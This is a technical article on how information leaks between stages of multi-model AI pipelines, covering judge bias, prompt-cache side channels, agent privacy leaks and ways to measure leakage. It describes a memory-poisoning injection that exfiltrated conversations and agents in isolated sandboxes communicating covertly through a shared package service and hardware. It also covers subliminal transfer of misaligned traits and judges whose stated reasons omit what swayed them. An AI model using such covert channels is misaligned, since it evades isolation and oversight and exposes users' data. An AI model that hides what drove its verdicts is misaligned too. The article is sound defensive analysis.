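# Unintended information channels between stages of multi-model pipelines

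## What a pipeline stage is meant not to see

Many AI systems pass work through several language models. One model drafts an answer, another edits it and a third scores it, or one model writes the examples on which developers train another. Engineers call this a pipeline. Each step is a stage, usually one model call or one training run, with defined inputs and outputs. Microsoft's support page *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* describes a commercial pipeline in which OpenAI's GPT generates a research report and Anthropic's Claude then goes over the draft to improve its structure and completeness.

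A stage is often useful partly because it lacks certain information, just as an examiner marks more fairly without seeing the candidates' names. Designers tend to assume that the stage lacks this information rather than check. A channel is any path, intended or not, by which the state of one stage can change what another stage observes. Ordinary prose can carry a lot of information between stages, not only in its content but also in its length, layout and habits of wording, and it may contain traces of whatever else was in the writing model's context.

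### Four common forms

In the most familiar kind of pipeline, one model writes an answer and a judge model scores it or compares it with other answers. The judge should not see which model wrote each answer, because the ranking should depend only on the answers. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built a small application, LLM Council, that works this way. According to VentureBeat, four models from different companies answer a query, and each then rates the others' answers, with the names removed, for accuracy and insight.

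Models can still favour their own answers when the names are removed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians, then rank all the answers with no names attached. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven did. All eight models showed this bias, including those whose answers the panel ranked last.

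Some designers withhold more than the author's name. Anthropic, for example, removes an agent's own messages from the input to the classifier that approves or blocks the agent's actions.

In a second form, a teacher model generates training data, a filter screens it, and developers train a student model on what remains. The filter is meant to keep the student from acquiring some trait of the teacher. If it fails, the student acquires a defect that the developers thought they had blocked. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues (2026) found that a student could acquire a teacher's fondness for owls, or its broadly misaligned behaviour, from number sequences alone, even after every reference to the trait had been rigorously removed. They call this effect subliminal learning.

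In a debate, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Each should weigh a peer's argument and ignore who the peer is. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested this by showing a model the unanimous wrong answer of seven peers. The prompt gave the peers no group label, placed them in the model's own group or placed them in another group, and one of the groupings was simply blue and green. Across 12 open-weight models and nine tasks, the models gave up their own judgement for the wrong answer in 13.3 percent of trials when the peers had no label, 16.7 percent when they were in the model's own group and 7.6 percent when they were in another.

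The lower figure is not reassuring, because the models were discounting outsiders without checking the answer. Conformity to the wrong answer rose to 21.4 percent when one peer from the other group gave the correct answer against a wrong majority from the model's own group. In debate transcripts from *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025), some agents had already reached the right conclusion and then deferred to an identified peer.

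The last form protects a planner from what another model reads. In an attack called prompt injection, an email might order an assistant to delete the whole mailbox, and a model that reads the order may follow it. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the assistant into two models. A quarantined model reads the untrusted message. A privileged model, the planner, controls the tools and never sees the message, only a reference. In Willison's example, the planner can ask for `$email-summary-1` to be shown to the user without reading the summary.

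This keeps the message's instructions away from the planner but does not make the message harmless. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can still corrupt an action through the arguments of a tool call, even when the model follows no instructions in the data. For instance, a planner that never read the email might send a file to an address that the email supplied.

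### A running example

Suppose a company uses four models, A, B, C and D, to answer its customers' questions. Each model receives the question and the customer's private record and writes an answer. A rewriter model edits the four answers into one house style. A judge then reads the question and the edited answers and ranks them. The customer gets the top answer, and the company uses the rankings to decide which models to keep paying for.

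The judge must not be able to identify which model wrote an answer (secret 1). If the judge comes from the same developer as model A and favours A's style, the company may drop a better model without noticing. The judge must also not be able to determine what the customer's private record says (secret 2). It may run on another firm's servers, which keep logs, and the customer never agreed to have their information stored there. A judge that could detect which customers were behind on payments might also rank the answers by an assessment of what such customers deserved.

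Secret 2 can leak without a direct quote from the record. If the record shows two missed payments, an answer that mentions them reveals the secret outright, but an answer that dwells on instalment plans also reveals a good part of it, and the rewriter may polish the sentence without removing the hint. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) reports that protected values in messages between agents often appear as paraphrase, because the sending model retells its task in its own words. A search for the exact text of the record would miss them.

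If the company showed the judge almost nothing, the judge would be little use. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied only what judges saw on seven public benchmarks. When a system revised its answers using feedback from a judge that lacked the material the answers had to follow, the answers ended up worse than the originals on both instruction following and question answering. On instruction following, they got worse with every round. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) reports a similar loss of up to 40 points of accuracy in chains where each stage reads only the previous stage's output.

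So the judge in the example needs something to check the answers against, perhaps the relevant rule from the company's refund policy. It may not need much, since in experiments by Kumar and colleagues, about a tenth of the source material provided almost all of the benefit.

### Confidentiality and integrity

Security engineers distinguish confidentiality, which limits who may learn something, from integrity, which limits who or what may alter it. Secret 2 is a matter of confidentiality. The company cares about Secret 1 mostly for integrity, because authorship should not affect the ranking, though it sounds like a matter of confidentiality. The planner that never reads email is almost entirely an integrity design, since the user is entitled to read the email and the danger is what the email can make the assistant do.

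A breach of integrity can lead to a breach of confidentiality. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on the ChatGPT app for macOS in which text from an untrusted document or website planted instructions in the app's "Memories" feature, which stores the user's preferences. The planted instructions then made the app send the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. A filter on outgoing secrets would have addressed only the breach of confidentiality.

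### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists studied the confidentiality half of the problem long before language models existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could give private data to a service, a program owned by someone else, without the service passing the data to its owner. Unlike a malfunction, which produces wrong outputs, such a leak generally leaves no sign. In the running example, the judge's rankings would look much the same whether or not the judge could tell the authors apart.

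Lampson listed the ways he could think of for a service to leak data to its owner. A service with memory can keep the data until its owner calls it. It can write the data to a file that the owner later reads. It can also encode data in the bill, because the owner must get a copy. A strict bill format limits this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes stronger measures. The service can also signal to any program running alongside it through the load it puts on the machine. This signal is noisy, but a suitable code can carry a message through it as long as the load has some effect on the other program.

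The note divides these leaks into three categories. Storage channels are places that one program writes and another reads. Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill. Covert channels, such as system load, are "not intended for information transfer at all". In a pipeline, the counterparts are a shared cache or log, the text of the answer, and the time the answer takes to arrive.

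Current definitions depend more on intention. An intended channel is a path that the designer built to carry information. A side channel reveals information that no one is trying to send, and a covert channel is a path not meant for communication that a sender uses on purpose. The same path can be a side channel or a covert channel. If model B is slower than the rest, the arrival time of its answers is a side channel for secret 1; if a model delayed its answers in order to signal, the timing would be a covert channel. The difference matters to a defender because an accidental leak stays closed once it is closed, whereas a deliberate sender can look for another path.

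Side channels first became notorious in hardware, where power consumption and timing can reveal a key that the main interface protects. *K-Bench* (2026) applies the idea to language-model agents. A method that stops a model from revealing personal data in its answers may still leave traces of that data in the model's reasoning, search queries or tool-call arguments.

Agents have also used unintended channels deliberately. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an incident during internal evaluations at OpenAI in 2026, in which agents in separate sandboxes communicated through a shared service that existed to supply software packages. The service was a storage channel in Lampson's sense because it held state that several runs could write to and read from.

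For pipelines of language models, the bill is probably the most instructive of the old examples. The judge has to receive the answers, so no one can close that path, and the answers carry the author's style and the customer's circumstances along with the permitted content.

Lampson proposed masking as a sufficient rule for legitimate and covert channels. It requires the caller, not the confined program, to determine everything the program puts into them. For the bill, the caller computes the charge from a published price list. For system load, masking may mean slowing the program to a pace fixed in advance. The rule has the same purpose as what theorists later named noninterference, the property that changing a secret cannot change anything an unauthorised stage observes.

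Masking can reduce performance. Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that closing covert channels seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty", according to a summary in lecture slides from Purdue University. Lampson had already described a less demanding option for a customer who can accept some leakage, which is to limit how much the channel can carry.

### Counting a secret in bits

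Any such limit needs a unit, and information theory supplies the bit. The entropy of a secret measures how uncertain someone is about it before seeing any evidence. If the possible values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

In the running example, each answer has four equally likely authors. Each author has probability ¼, and log₂ ¼ is −2, so H = 4 × ¼ × 2 = 2 bits. This means two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the author, first "Is it A or B?" and then one that separates the remaining pair. Entropy is lower when one model writes most of the answers, because the author is easier to guess.

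Mutual information measures how much an observation reduces that uncertainty on average. It equals the entropy of the secret minus the entropy that remains after the observation. Suppose A and B always open with a bulleted list, C and D never do, and the rewriter doesn't change the openings. Seeing the opening leaves a judge with two equally likely candidates, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the opening carries 2 − 1 = 1 bit about the author. An observation unrelated to authorship carries 0 bits, and one that always identifies the author carries the full 2.

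The number of bits disclosed does not measure the harm. For example, whether a customer has missed a payment is at most 1 bit, but it may be the most damaging fact in the record.

### Present, usable, used

Mutual information shows whether a secret is present in an output. It does not show whether the next stage can use the information or whether it does, though people often treat it as showing both.

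Information is present in an output if an ideal reader with unlimited computing power could recover it. If an answer arrived with an encrypted copy of the customer's record attached, the record would be present, but a judge without the key could not use it. Whether information is usable depends on the reader. In the experiments of Cloud and colleagues, number sequences passed the trait on only to students whose base model was the same as the teacher's or behaved like it. A company that replaces its judge with a newer model may therefore make harmless traces usable, even if the answers stay the same.

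A model may not use information even when it is in plain view, so use has to be judged from the model's behaviour. For 200 of their questions, Ansari and colleagues printed the author's name beside every answer. The judges' preference for their own answers shrank slightly, from 1.24 ranking positions to 1.15, so they made little use of the names. Something in the answers themselves moved their rankings, and a judge can respond to a familiar style without identifying its source.

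Instructions can also change how a model uses information in its prompt. Soffer and colleagues asked their models to reason step by step, with the same group labels still in the prompt. Conformity was 6.7 percent with no labels, 8.1 percent for the model's own group and 5.6 percent for the other group. Neither difference from the unlabelled rate was statistically significant.

Asking the judge for its reasons does not show whether it used a secret. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) attached invented labels to pairs of texts, swapped the labels, and compared the judges' verdicts with their stated reasons. For pairs of creative texts, swapping "old (1950)" and "new (2025)" changed Claude 3 Haiku's rate of choosing the first text by 71 percentage points, but its written reasons never mentioned the date. The six judges were older models, but the finding gives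 no reason to trust a newer judge's explanations without testing them. A more direct test is to change only the secret and see whether the verdicts change.

The two secrets in the running example need different standards. A company that wants a fair ranking can tolerate a judge that could identify the author, as long as this doesn't affect the ranking, though the next model update could change that. The customer's record needs a stricter standard, because the missed payments are disclosed once another firm's logs contain a text from which somebody could infer them, even if the judge doesn't use the information.

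## Listing the paths by which information can reach a later stage

Before measuring or blocking leaks, the designer of a pipeline has to decide what each stage is allowed to know and identify how other information could reach it. The designer records the permissions in a table with a row for each stage and a column for each secret, where each cell shows whether that stage is allowed to know that secret. The designer then lists every path from one stage to another, including those nobody designed to carry information. A leak is possible wherever a path runs from a stage that holds a secret to a stage that isn't allowed to know it.

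### Stages against secrets

In the running example, the table needs rows for more than the six models. The firm that hosts the judge needs one because it can read whatever the judge reads, and keeps it in logs. The company's record of the rankings also needs one, because it must contain the authors' names for the company to decide which models to keep.

| Who or what | May know who wrote each answer (secret 1) | May know the customer's record (secret 2) |
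|---|---|---|
| Models A, B, C and D | Each its own answer only | Yes |
| Rewriter | No | Only what the answers repeat |
| Judge | No | No |
| The judge's host and its logs | No | No |
| The company's record of rankings | Yes | No |
| The customer | Makes no difference | Yes, their own |

Filling in the last column exposes a flaw in the design. A customer who asks why their service has stopped needs an answer that mentions the two missed payments, but the judge has to rank that answer without learning about them. The pipeline as described cannot meet both requirements. The company could show the judge a copy with placeholders in place of the customer's details, then restore the details before sending the winning answer. Or it could run the judge on its own servers, which would keep the details out of the other firm's logs but would not stop the judge from ranking answers differently for customers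 in arrears.

One column for the whole record is also too coarse. To rank answers about a late fee, the judge may need the customer's contract type, but it doesn't need their name. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a benchmark of privacy leaks in multi-agent systems, sets permissions field by field. For each type of work, two experts rated every private field on a four-point scale from "definitely not required" to "definitely required", and a field was allowed only if both rated it in the upper half. The typical scenario had 29 private fields, and the task needed three of them. Permission could also depend on the channel, so an agent might be allowed to send a field to another agent but not to write it to a log. The experts agreed well but not perfectly, which is a reason to have two people fill in the table separately and then discuss the cells where they differ.

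### Paths between stages

Six models make 30 ordered pairs, since each could send something to the other five. The table rules out most of them. For secret 2, only five pairs matter, those from the four writing models and the rewriter to the judge. But several paths may connect a single pair, and some run through things that are not stages, such as a log or the program that assembles the prompts.

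A path can deliver only information that the receiver can observe. A judge that the company calls once, with no tools, observes only its prompt. It cannot time a response or open a log file, though its host can, and so can an agent with the right tools. This shortens the list considerably, but the designer still has to follow each path to the point where it enters a prompt. For example, if model B is slow and the program that builds the judge's prompt adds each answer as it arrives, B's answer will usually come last, and its position will give the judge information about the delay. Shuffling the answers after all four have arrived closes that path.

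For the running example, the list might begin like this:

| Path | From | To | What it could carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the answers | Models A to D, through the rewriter | Judge and its host | Both secrets |
| Order of the answers | Models A to D, through the program that builds the prompt | Judge | Secret 1 |
| File names, request numbers and other labels | The same program | Judge and its host | Secret 1 and the customer's identity |
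| Memory kept between customers | Rewriter, on an earlier case | Judge, on a later case | Secret 2, for the earlier customer |
| Prompt cache | Models A to D | Anyone whose requests share the cache | Parts of secret 2 |
| Logs | Every stage | Staff and programs that read them | Both secrets |
| Shared file or package store | Any stage with tools | Any other stage with tools | Both secrets |

The first row includes stylistic fingerprints, the habits of wording and layout that reveal which model wrote a text. The fourth row is easy to miss because a diagram of the pipeline usually shows a single case. If the rewriter keeps its conversation history from one customer to the next, a detail from Monday's record can appear in an answer that the judge reads on Tuesday. Retries and fallbacks also need their own rows. If a request to model C fails and the program sends it to a substitute at another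 provider, the customer's record reaches a provider that the normal route doesn't use.

### What a check of the final answer misses

Many privacy checks cover only the text that reaches the user. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe a healthcare workflow in which a scheduling agent returned a clean appointment confirmation but included the patient's complete medical record in its message to a second agent.

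To find out how common this is, they wrote 1,000 scenarios, 250 each in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. In half of them, nobody attacks the system. In a quarter, the agents read hostile material such as a poisoned document, and in the remaining quarter, an attacker controls part of the system. They tested five models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large. Each model handled each scenario once as a single agent and once as a coordinator delegating work to a second agent. This produced 4,979 usable runs, each containing both versions.

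A run counted as leaking if a private field outside the allowed set appeared in a channel, whether quoted or paraphrased. The detector first searched for planted markers, then checked for recognisable formats such as card numbers, and finally used a language model to find paraphrases. On a labelled test set, the full detector caught 93 percent of the leaks, compared with 8 percent for the marker search alone.

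The benchmark covers seven channels. Two of them, shared memory and messages between agents, are internal. The other five cross the system's boundary and are external.

| Channel | Type | Runs that leaked, with two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | External | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | Internal | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | Internal | 46.7% |
| Inputs to tools | External | 62% to 86%, depending on the model (100 scenarios each) |
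| System logs | External | Higher than tool inputs in the same sample |
| Outputs from tools | External | Case study only |
| Saved files and records | External | Case study only |

With a single agent, 43.2 percent of final outputs leaked, and splitting the work between two agents lowered that rate. El Yagoubi and colleagues note that the more structured prompts in the two-agent version may explain part of the improvement. Counting final outputs, messages and memory together, however, the two-agent version leaked more, in 68.9 percent of runs.

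In 41.7 percent of all runs, an internal channel leaked but the final output was clean. These were about 60 percent of the runs that leaked. The paper describes the 41.7 percent figure as the share of violations that an audit of outputs would miss, but it is a share of all runs, including those with no leak. In healthcare, 62.4 percent of all runs leaked internally but would have passed an output audit, compared with 24.6 percent in corporate work.

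Every model leaked more often in messages than in final outputs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rates (3.3 percent for outputs and 28.1 percent for messages), and Mistral Large had the highest (47.5 and 96.2 percent). These models are old and newer ones may well do better, so the percentages are a poor guide to current pipelines. The gap between messages and outputs is more likely to last, because agents tend to pass on the whole context of a task when they delegate.

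Messages leaked about as often in runs with no attack (69.3 percent) as in those with the strongest attacks (66.3 percent). A designer should therefore expect oversharing even from agents that are only trying to be helpful. In a smaller test of four agent frameworks, the paper reports a lower rate without attacks, 28 to 35 percent. It attributes the difference to the attacks in the main experiment, but its own breakdown by attack level contradicts that explanation.

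Private data leaked into logs more often than into tool inputs because the logs often included the models' reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed private data to tools in 74 percent of the sampled scenarios, but its logs contained private data in 85 percent. In the other scenarios where the logs contained private data, the model had evidently kept it out of the tool call but included it in its reasoning.

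Filtering the final output did not reduce leaks through internal channels. On a smaller set of scenarios that demanded more disclosure, one filter cut leaks in the final output from 48 percent to 1 percent but left the internal rate at 31 percent. An instruction to respect privacy reduced the output rate to 19 percent and the internal rate only to 29 percent. El Yagoubi and colleagues then built a prototype that masked disallowed fields in messages and memory as well. Internal leaks fell from 31.5 to 2.4 percent, and the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6 to 73.9 percent. When they stopped agents from sharing any sensitive data, in 50 separate scenarios, completion dropped to between 35 and 65 percent.

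AgentLeak treats any unnecessary sharing as a leak, even between two agents that the same company runs and trusts. El Yagoubi and colleagues say that such sharing breaks a policy of sharing as little as possible but does not necessarily breach confidentiality. Their split between internal and external channels is also hard to apply to the running example. The company's prompt to the judge looks internal because it is a message between stages, but it goes to another firm's servers. For the list of paths, it is more useful to record who runs each end and who can read what passes between them.

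### Intermediate representations

AgentLeak's channels carry text and structured data, but stages can also exchange intermediate representations, which are vectors (lists of numbers) that a model computes on the way from input to output. For instance, a voice assistant may turn a recording into vectors and pass them to a language model without producing a transcript.

A speech recording contains evidence of the speaker's age, gender, accent, emotional state and identity, as well as their words. In *Sensitive Speaker Attribute Leakage in Speech–LLM Pipelines*, Sepanta and Brutti (2026) used a classifier to test how well such attributes could be inferred at different stages of a pipeline, and tried to mask chosen attributes. Both the amount of leakage and the success of the masking varied with the stage and the attribute.

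So a test showing that accent is hard to recover at one stage is not evidence about age, or about the next stage. If the company in the running example added a telephone line, each speaker attribute would need its own column in the table. Passing a transcript to the writing models would remove the sound of the voice, but the transcript would keep whatever the customer's choice of words suggests about them. Passing vectors might preserve much more, and nobody could check by reading them.

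### Prompt caches

Providers also store intermediate representations for reuse. When a model reads a prompt, it computes vectors called keys and values for each token (a word or part of a word). If the next prompt starts with the same text, the serving software can save time and money by fetching these vectors from a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025), which the NDSS security conference accepted for 2026, is about the privacy risks of the stored keys and values.

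The cache also creates a timing side channel. A prompt gets a faster response if its beginning is already in the cache. If customers share a cache, a fast response can therefore reveal that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. The peer-reviewed paper *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies leaks through caches that several users share.

Commercial services had the problem too. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li et al., 2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. It compared response times for prompts that might be in the cache with those for random prompts that could not be, first within one account and then between accounts in different organisations. It detected caching at eight providers. At seven of these (Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate), at least one model had a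 cache shared by all its customers.

At OpenAI and Azure, the affected model turns text into vectors for search. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared cached prompts only within a customer's organisation, as the companies had documented. After Gu and colleagues told the providers about their findings, at least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its search model before the paper came out.

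The signal was clear for long prompts and fell to chance as the matching text got shorter. Gu and colleagues could confirm a prompt they already had, but they could not reconstruct an unknown one token by token. One difficulty was that each guess entered the cache, where it could later produce a false match.

*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) traces such leaks to software that looks up an entry by its text alone, regardless of who sent it. Tying each entry to an authenticated user removes the problem if the provider can tell users apart. Often it cannot, because many companies buy access through a relay, a service that passes their requests on to several providers. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) found in *KeyPooling* that a relay can undo the provider's separation of users by sending all its customers' requests through one account, so that the provider sees them as a single customer.

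Sun and colleagues tested five open-source relay programs with OpenAI and Anthropic. None gave each customer a separate provider account by default, and when customers shared one, all five let one customer detect what another had cached. The same happened on OpenRouter, a large commercial relay, for 12 of the 28 model listings they tested, which carried about a third of the eligible traffic. A relay can't always solve this by opening more accounts. OpenAI separates caches by organisation. Anthropic's own service separates them by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation, but allows only 100 per organisation. A relay with more customers than that has to put some of them in the same workspace, where they share a cache unless the relay adds its own separation.

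In these tests, Sun and colleagues relied mostly on the number of cached tokens that providers report for each prompt, rather than on timing. Like the bill in Lampson's note, this count is a legitimate output that can carry secret information. Gu and colleagues had already found that DeepSeek's response times did not reveal which prompts were cached, but its reported counts did. They suggested that a provider could delay cached responses to match the timing of uncached ones. This would close the timing path, but the count would still show which prompts were cached.

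The number can support more than a yes-or-no check. On one commercial route, Sun and colleagues used it to recover eight consecutive positions (16 bits) of a text they had planted. However, the method needed stable routing and precise counts.

A company can use two accounts that it controls to test whether its own route shares a cache between accounts. In the procedure that Sun and colleagues used, the first account sends a long random text, the second sends the same text, and the first then repeats it. Finally, the second account sends a different random text, which should show no reuse. If the second account's first request shows reuse and its last does not, the two accounts share a cache. The first account's repeat is needed because, if the second account's first request shows no reuse, either the accounts could be separate or the cache might not have stored the text.

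Separation need not cost much. In the running example, every prompt to model A might start with several pages of fixed instructions, followed by the customer's record. The instructions contain no secrets, so all customers can share them, and the separation can begin at the record. When Sun and colleagues modelled this arrangement on replayed requests, it kept most of the savings from caching and raised costs by 1.7 to 2.5 percent. However, the separation has to hold at every later hop. In one of their tests, a second relay further along overwrote the customer's identity and reopened the path.

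### Shared stores and hardware

Any service that agents can both write to and read from is a possible covert channel. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages through a shared package service at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) covered communication across isolated tasks in the company's containment tests. Tom's Hardware reported that when separated agents in those tests were asked to communicate, they did so through shared hardware.

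The designer should list everything that two stages share, including services that aren't meant for communication. For a file store, a package cache or a log, the entry should name every stage that can write to it and every stage that can read it. Read access includes seeing which items exist or what other users have requested, even without opening anything. For shared hardware, the entry only needs to record which stages run on the same machine. A judge without tools can do little with shared hardware, but the entry will matter if someone later lets the judge run code.

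## Measuring how much information gets through

A list of paths shows where a secret could travel, but it doesn't measure how much of the secret arrives. The company in the running example can separately test whether the information is present, usable or used. To test for presence, it can train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to guess the secret from the text that the judge receives. If the classifier succeeds, the secret is present in the text. The company can also measure usable information, which is how much the text helps a chosen class of readers predict the secret. To test for use, it can run a swap test, changing only the secret and checking whether the judge's rankings change. If they do, the judge uses the secret.

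### Training a classifier to guess the secret

To test secret 1, the company collects edited answers exactly as the judge would see them and keeps a separate record of who wrote each one. It trains the classifier on the answers to some of the questions, then has it guess who wrote the answers to other questions. All four models answer the same questions, so random guesses would be right 25 percent of the time. If the classifier reliably does better than that, the answers must carry information about their authors, even if the classifier works nothing like the judge.

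If the classifier fails, the company learns much less, because the classifier may be the wrong kind or may have been trained on too few examples. *F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) compares a classifier's error with the Bayes risk, the error of the best possible guesser. For some kinds of classifier, the error approaches the Bayes risk as the number of examples grows, but no method can guarantee how close the error will be after a given number of examples.

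In one system that Cherubin and colleagues simulated, a method that counted how often each output occurred with each secret needed 35,016 examples before its estimate settled. A method that looked for the most similar earlier output needed 333. An analyst who had a thousand examples and used only the counting method could have badly underestimated the leak. In another system, designed to mislead the similarity method, the counting method needed fewer examples. Cherubin and colleagues therefore recommend trying several methods. A company that picks the best of several classifiers should measure that classifier's accuracy on answers that weren't used to choose it.

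### From accuracy to bits

Accuracies are hard to compare between secrets. An accuracy of 60 percent is a lot when there are four possible authors, but not much when the secret is yes or no. Fano's inequality converts an accuracy into a lower bound on the mutual information in bits.

Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain it roughly as follows. Someone who knows the classifier's guess may still be unsure whether the guess is right and, if it is wrong, which of the other authors is the true one. If the classifier is wrong with probability p and there are M possible authors, the uncertainty that remains is at most

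h(p) + p log₂(M − 1), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

If the M possible authors are equally likely, the initial uncertainty is log₂ M bits, so the classifier's guess carries at least log₂ M − h(p) − p log₂(M − 1) bits about the author, where p is the classifier's error rate and h is the binary entropy function. The text carries at least as much information as the guess, because the classifier computed the guess from the text alone.

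Researchers who tested whether a program could recognise which model wrote a text have reported accuracies of 70.4 and 99.6 percent. For four equally likely authors, the calculation is:

| Accuracy | p | h(p) | p log₂ 3 | Minimum mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70.4% | 0.296 | 0.8763 | 0.4691 | 2 − 0.8763 − 0.4691 ≈ 0.65 bits |
| 99.6% | 0.004 | 0.0376 | 0.0063 | 2 − 0.0376 − 0.0063 ≈ 1.96 bits |

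The true figures may be higher, since a better classifier might exist. But an accuracy measured on a small sample could be too high by chance, so a careful analyst uses the lower end of its confidence interval in the formula.

Mutual information is an average, and it does not directly show how likely someone is to guess the secret. Geoffrey Smith proposed a measure for that purpose in 2009, called min-entropy leakage. As Cherubin and colleagues explain, mutual information corresponds to an attacker who can keep guessing, whereas Smith's attacker gets one try. The leakage is

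log₂(chance of guessing right with the text ÷ chance of guessing right without it).

At 70.4 percent accuracy, this is log₂(0.704 ÷ 0.25) = log₂ 2.816 ≈ 1.49 bits, and at 99.6 percent, it is log₂(0.996 ÷ 0.25) = log₂ 3.984 ≈ 1.99 bits. Each bit doubles the chance of a correct guess. These figures are also minimums, because the best possible guesser may do better than the classifier.

Min-entropy leakage can be zero even when the text carries information. Suppose 10 of 100 customers have missed a payment, and answers dwell on instalment plans for 4 of those 10 and 6 of the other 90. A reader who sees such an answer should raise the probability of a missed payment from 10 to 40 percent. But the best guess is still that the customer has paid, and it is right for 90 of the 100 customers with or without the answers. The min-entropy leakage is therefore zero, while the mutual information is about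 0.05 bits. For a rare and damaging secret like this one, the company should calculate both.

### Usable information

The result of a classifier test depends on which classifier is used. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) includes this dependence in its definition of usable information. The analyst first chooses a set of classifiers, V, such as all those that could result from training a particular small language model. The analyst then finds the classifier in V that best predicts the secret without the text, and the one that best predicts it with the text.

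The score for each prediction is its surprise, −log₂ of the probability that the reader gave to the true answer. Usable information is the amount by which the text reduces the average surprise:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

Here X is the text, Y is the secret and ∅ means no text. H_V is the lowest average surprise that any reader in V can achieve.

If four authors are equally likely, the best prediction without the text is 25 percent each, which gives a surprise of 2 bits. Suppose that with the text, the best reader assigns the true author probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 on four answers. The surprises are 0.32, 1, 1 and 3.32 bits, which average 1.41, so the usable information is 2 − 1.41 = 0.59 bits. A real estimate would need far more than four answers.

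*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that the figure for a single text can be negative. The last answer in the example scores 2 − 3.32 = −1.32 bits because its text misled the reader. The true average cannot be negative, because Xu and colleagues require the class of readers to include some that ignore the text.

If V includes every possible reader, usable information equals mutual information. If V is limited, processing a text can increase its usable information about a secret, as decryption does, even though no processing can increase its mutual information with that secret. In the running example, the rewriter might gather three scattered hints about a customer's debts into one clear sentence. The judge could then find the secret more easily, although the rewriter never saw the record. The company should therefore take its measurements on the rewritten text that the judge receives.

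The choice of readers also affects how accurately the company can estimate the figure. A very simple class of readers may miss the pattern, and a very flexible one may memorise the examples. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that grows with the flexibility of the class and typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples.

The most relevant reader is the judge itself, but the probabilities language models report are hard to compare across models. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) replaces the surprise score with any measure of success, such as accuracy, to compare readers who can decode a hidden message with those who cannot. The company could ask its judge model to name the author of each answer. If it were right 40 percent of the time instead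 of 25, the text could improve the judge's accuracy by at least 15 percentage points. A better prompt or some training might raise that number.

### Swapping the secret

A swap test shows whether the judge's rankings depend on the secret. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, treat this kind of check as a hypothesis test of whether the change affects the distribution of the model's outputs. Comparing one output from each version is not enough, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

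Suppose the program that builds the judge's prompt has left file names such as `model-a.txt` above the answers. The company takes 200 questions and shows the judge each set of four answers twice. In the first version, every answer has its own file name. In the second, the names of A's and B's answers have changed places, and nothing else is different. The company then checks which of the two answers the judge ranked higher. These are made-up results:

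| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| A's answer above B's in both versions | 86 |
| B's answer above A's in both versions | 80 |
| A's answer above B's only when it carried A's name | 26 |
| A's answer above B's only when it carried B's name | 8 |

A's answer won on 112 questions when labeled with A's name and on 94 when labeled with B's name, a difference of 18 questions, or 9 percentage points.

A permutation test shows how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. If the names have no effect, each of a question's two verdicts was equally likely to come from either version. The company therefore uses a computer that randomly swaps or keeps each question's two verdicts, with equal probability, then recalculates the difference, and repeats this 10,000 times. Suppose 29 of the repetitions produce a difference of at least 18 questions in either direction. The formula in Rauba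 and colleagues gives a p-value of (29 + 1) ÷ (10,000 + 1), or about 0.003. Chance would rarely produce such a difference, so the company can conclude that the file names affect the ranking.

*MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with a real judge. The system answers questions about Korean policy reports, and its last stage checks the answer. When the researchers removed the record of that check from the material shown to the judge, some grades changed although the answers were identical. Average correctness, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 1.544 with the record and 1.500 without it.

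For the customer's record, the company has to make the swap earlier, changing two missed payments to none in the record and rerunning the whole pipeline. It can compare the judge's rankings, but to protect secret 2 it should also compare the texts that reach the judge, since these end up in another firm's logs. To compare free text, Rauba and colleagues generate several outputs for each version and calculate how similar in meaning the outputs are within the first version and between the two versions. They then shuffle the outputs between the versions and recalculate. Shuffling the similarity scores instead would be a mistake, because scores that share an output are correlated.

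Style is the hardest thing to swap, because another author would usually write different content too. The company would need the same content in two styles, and somebody would have to check that the content matched.
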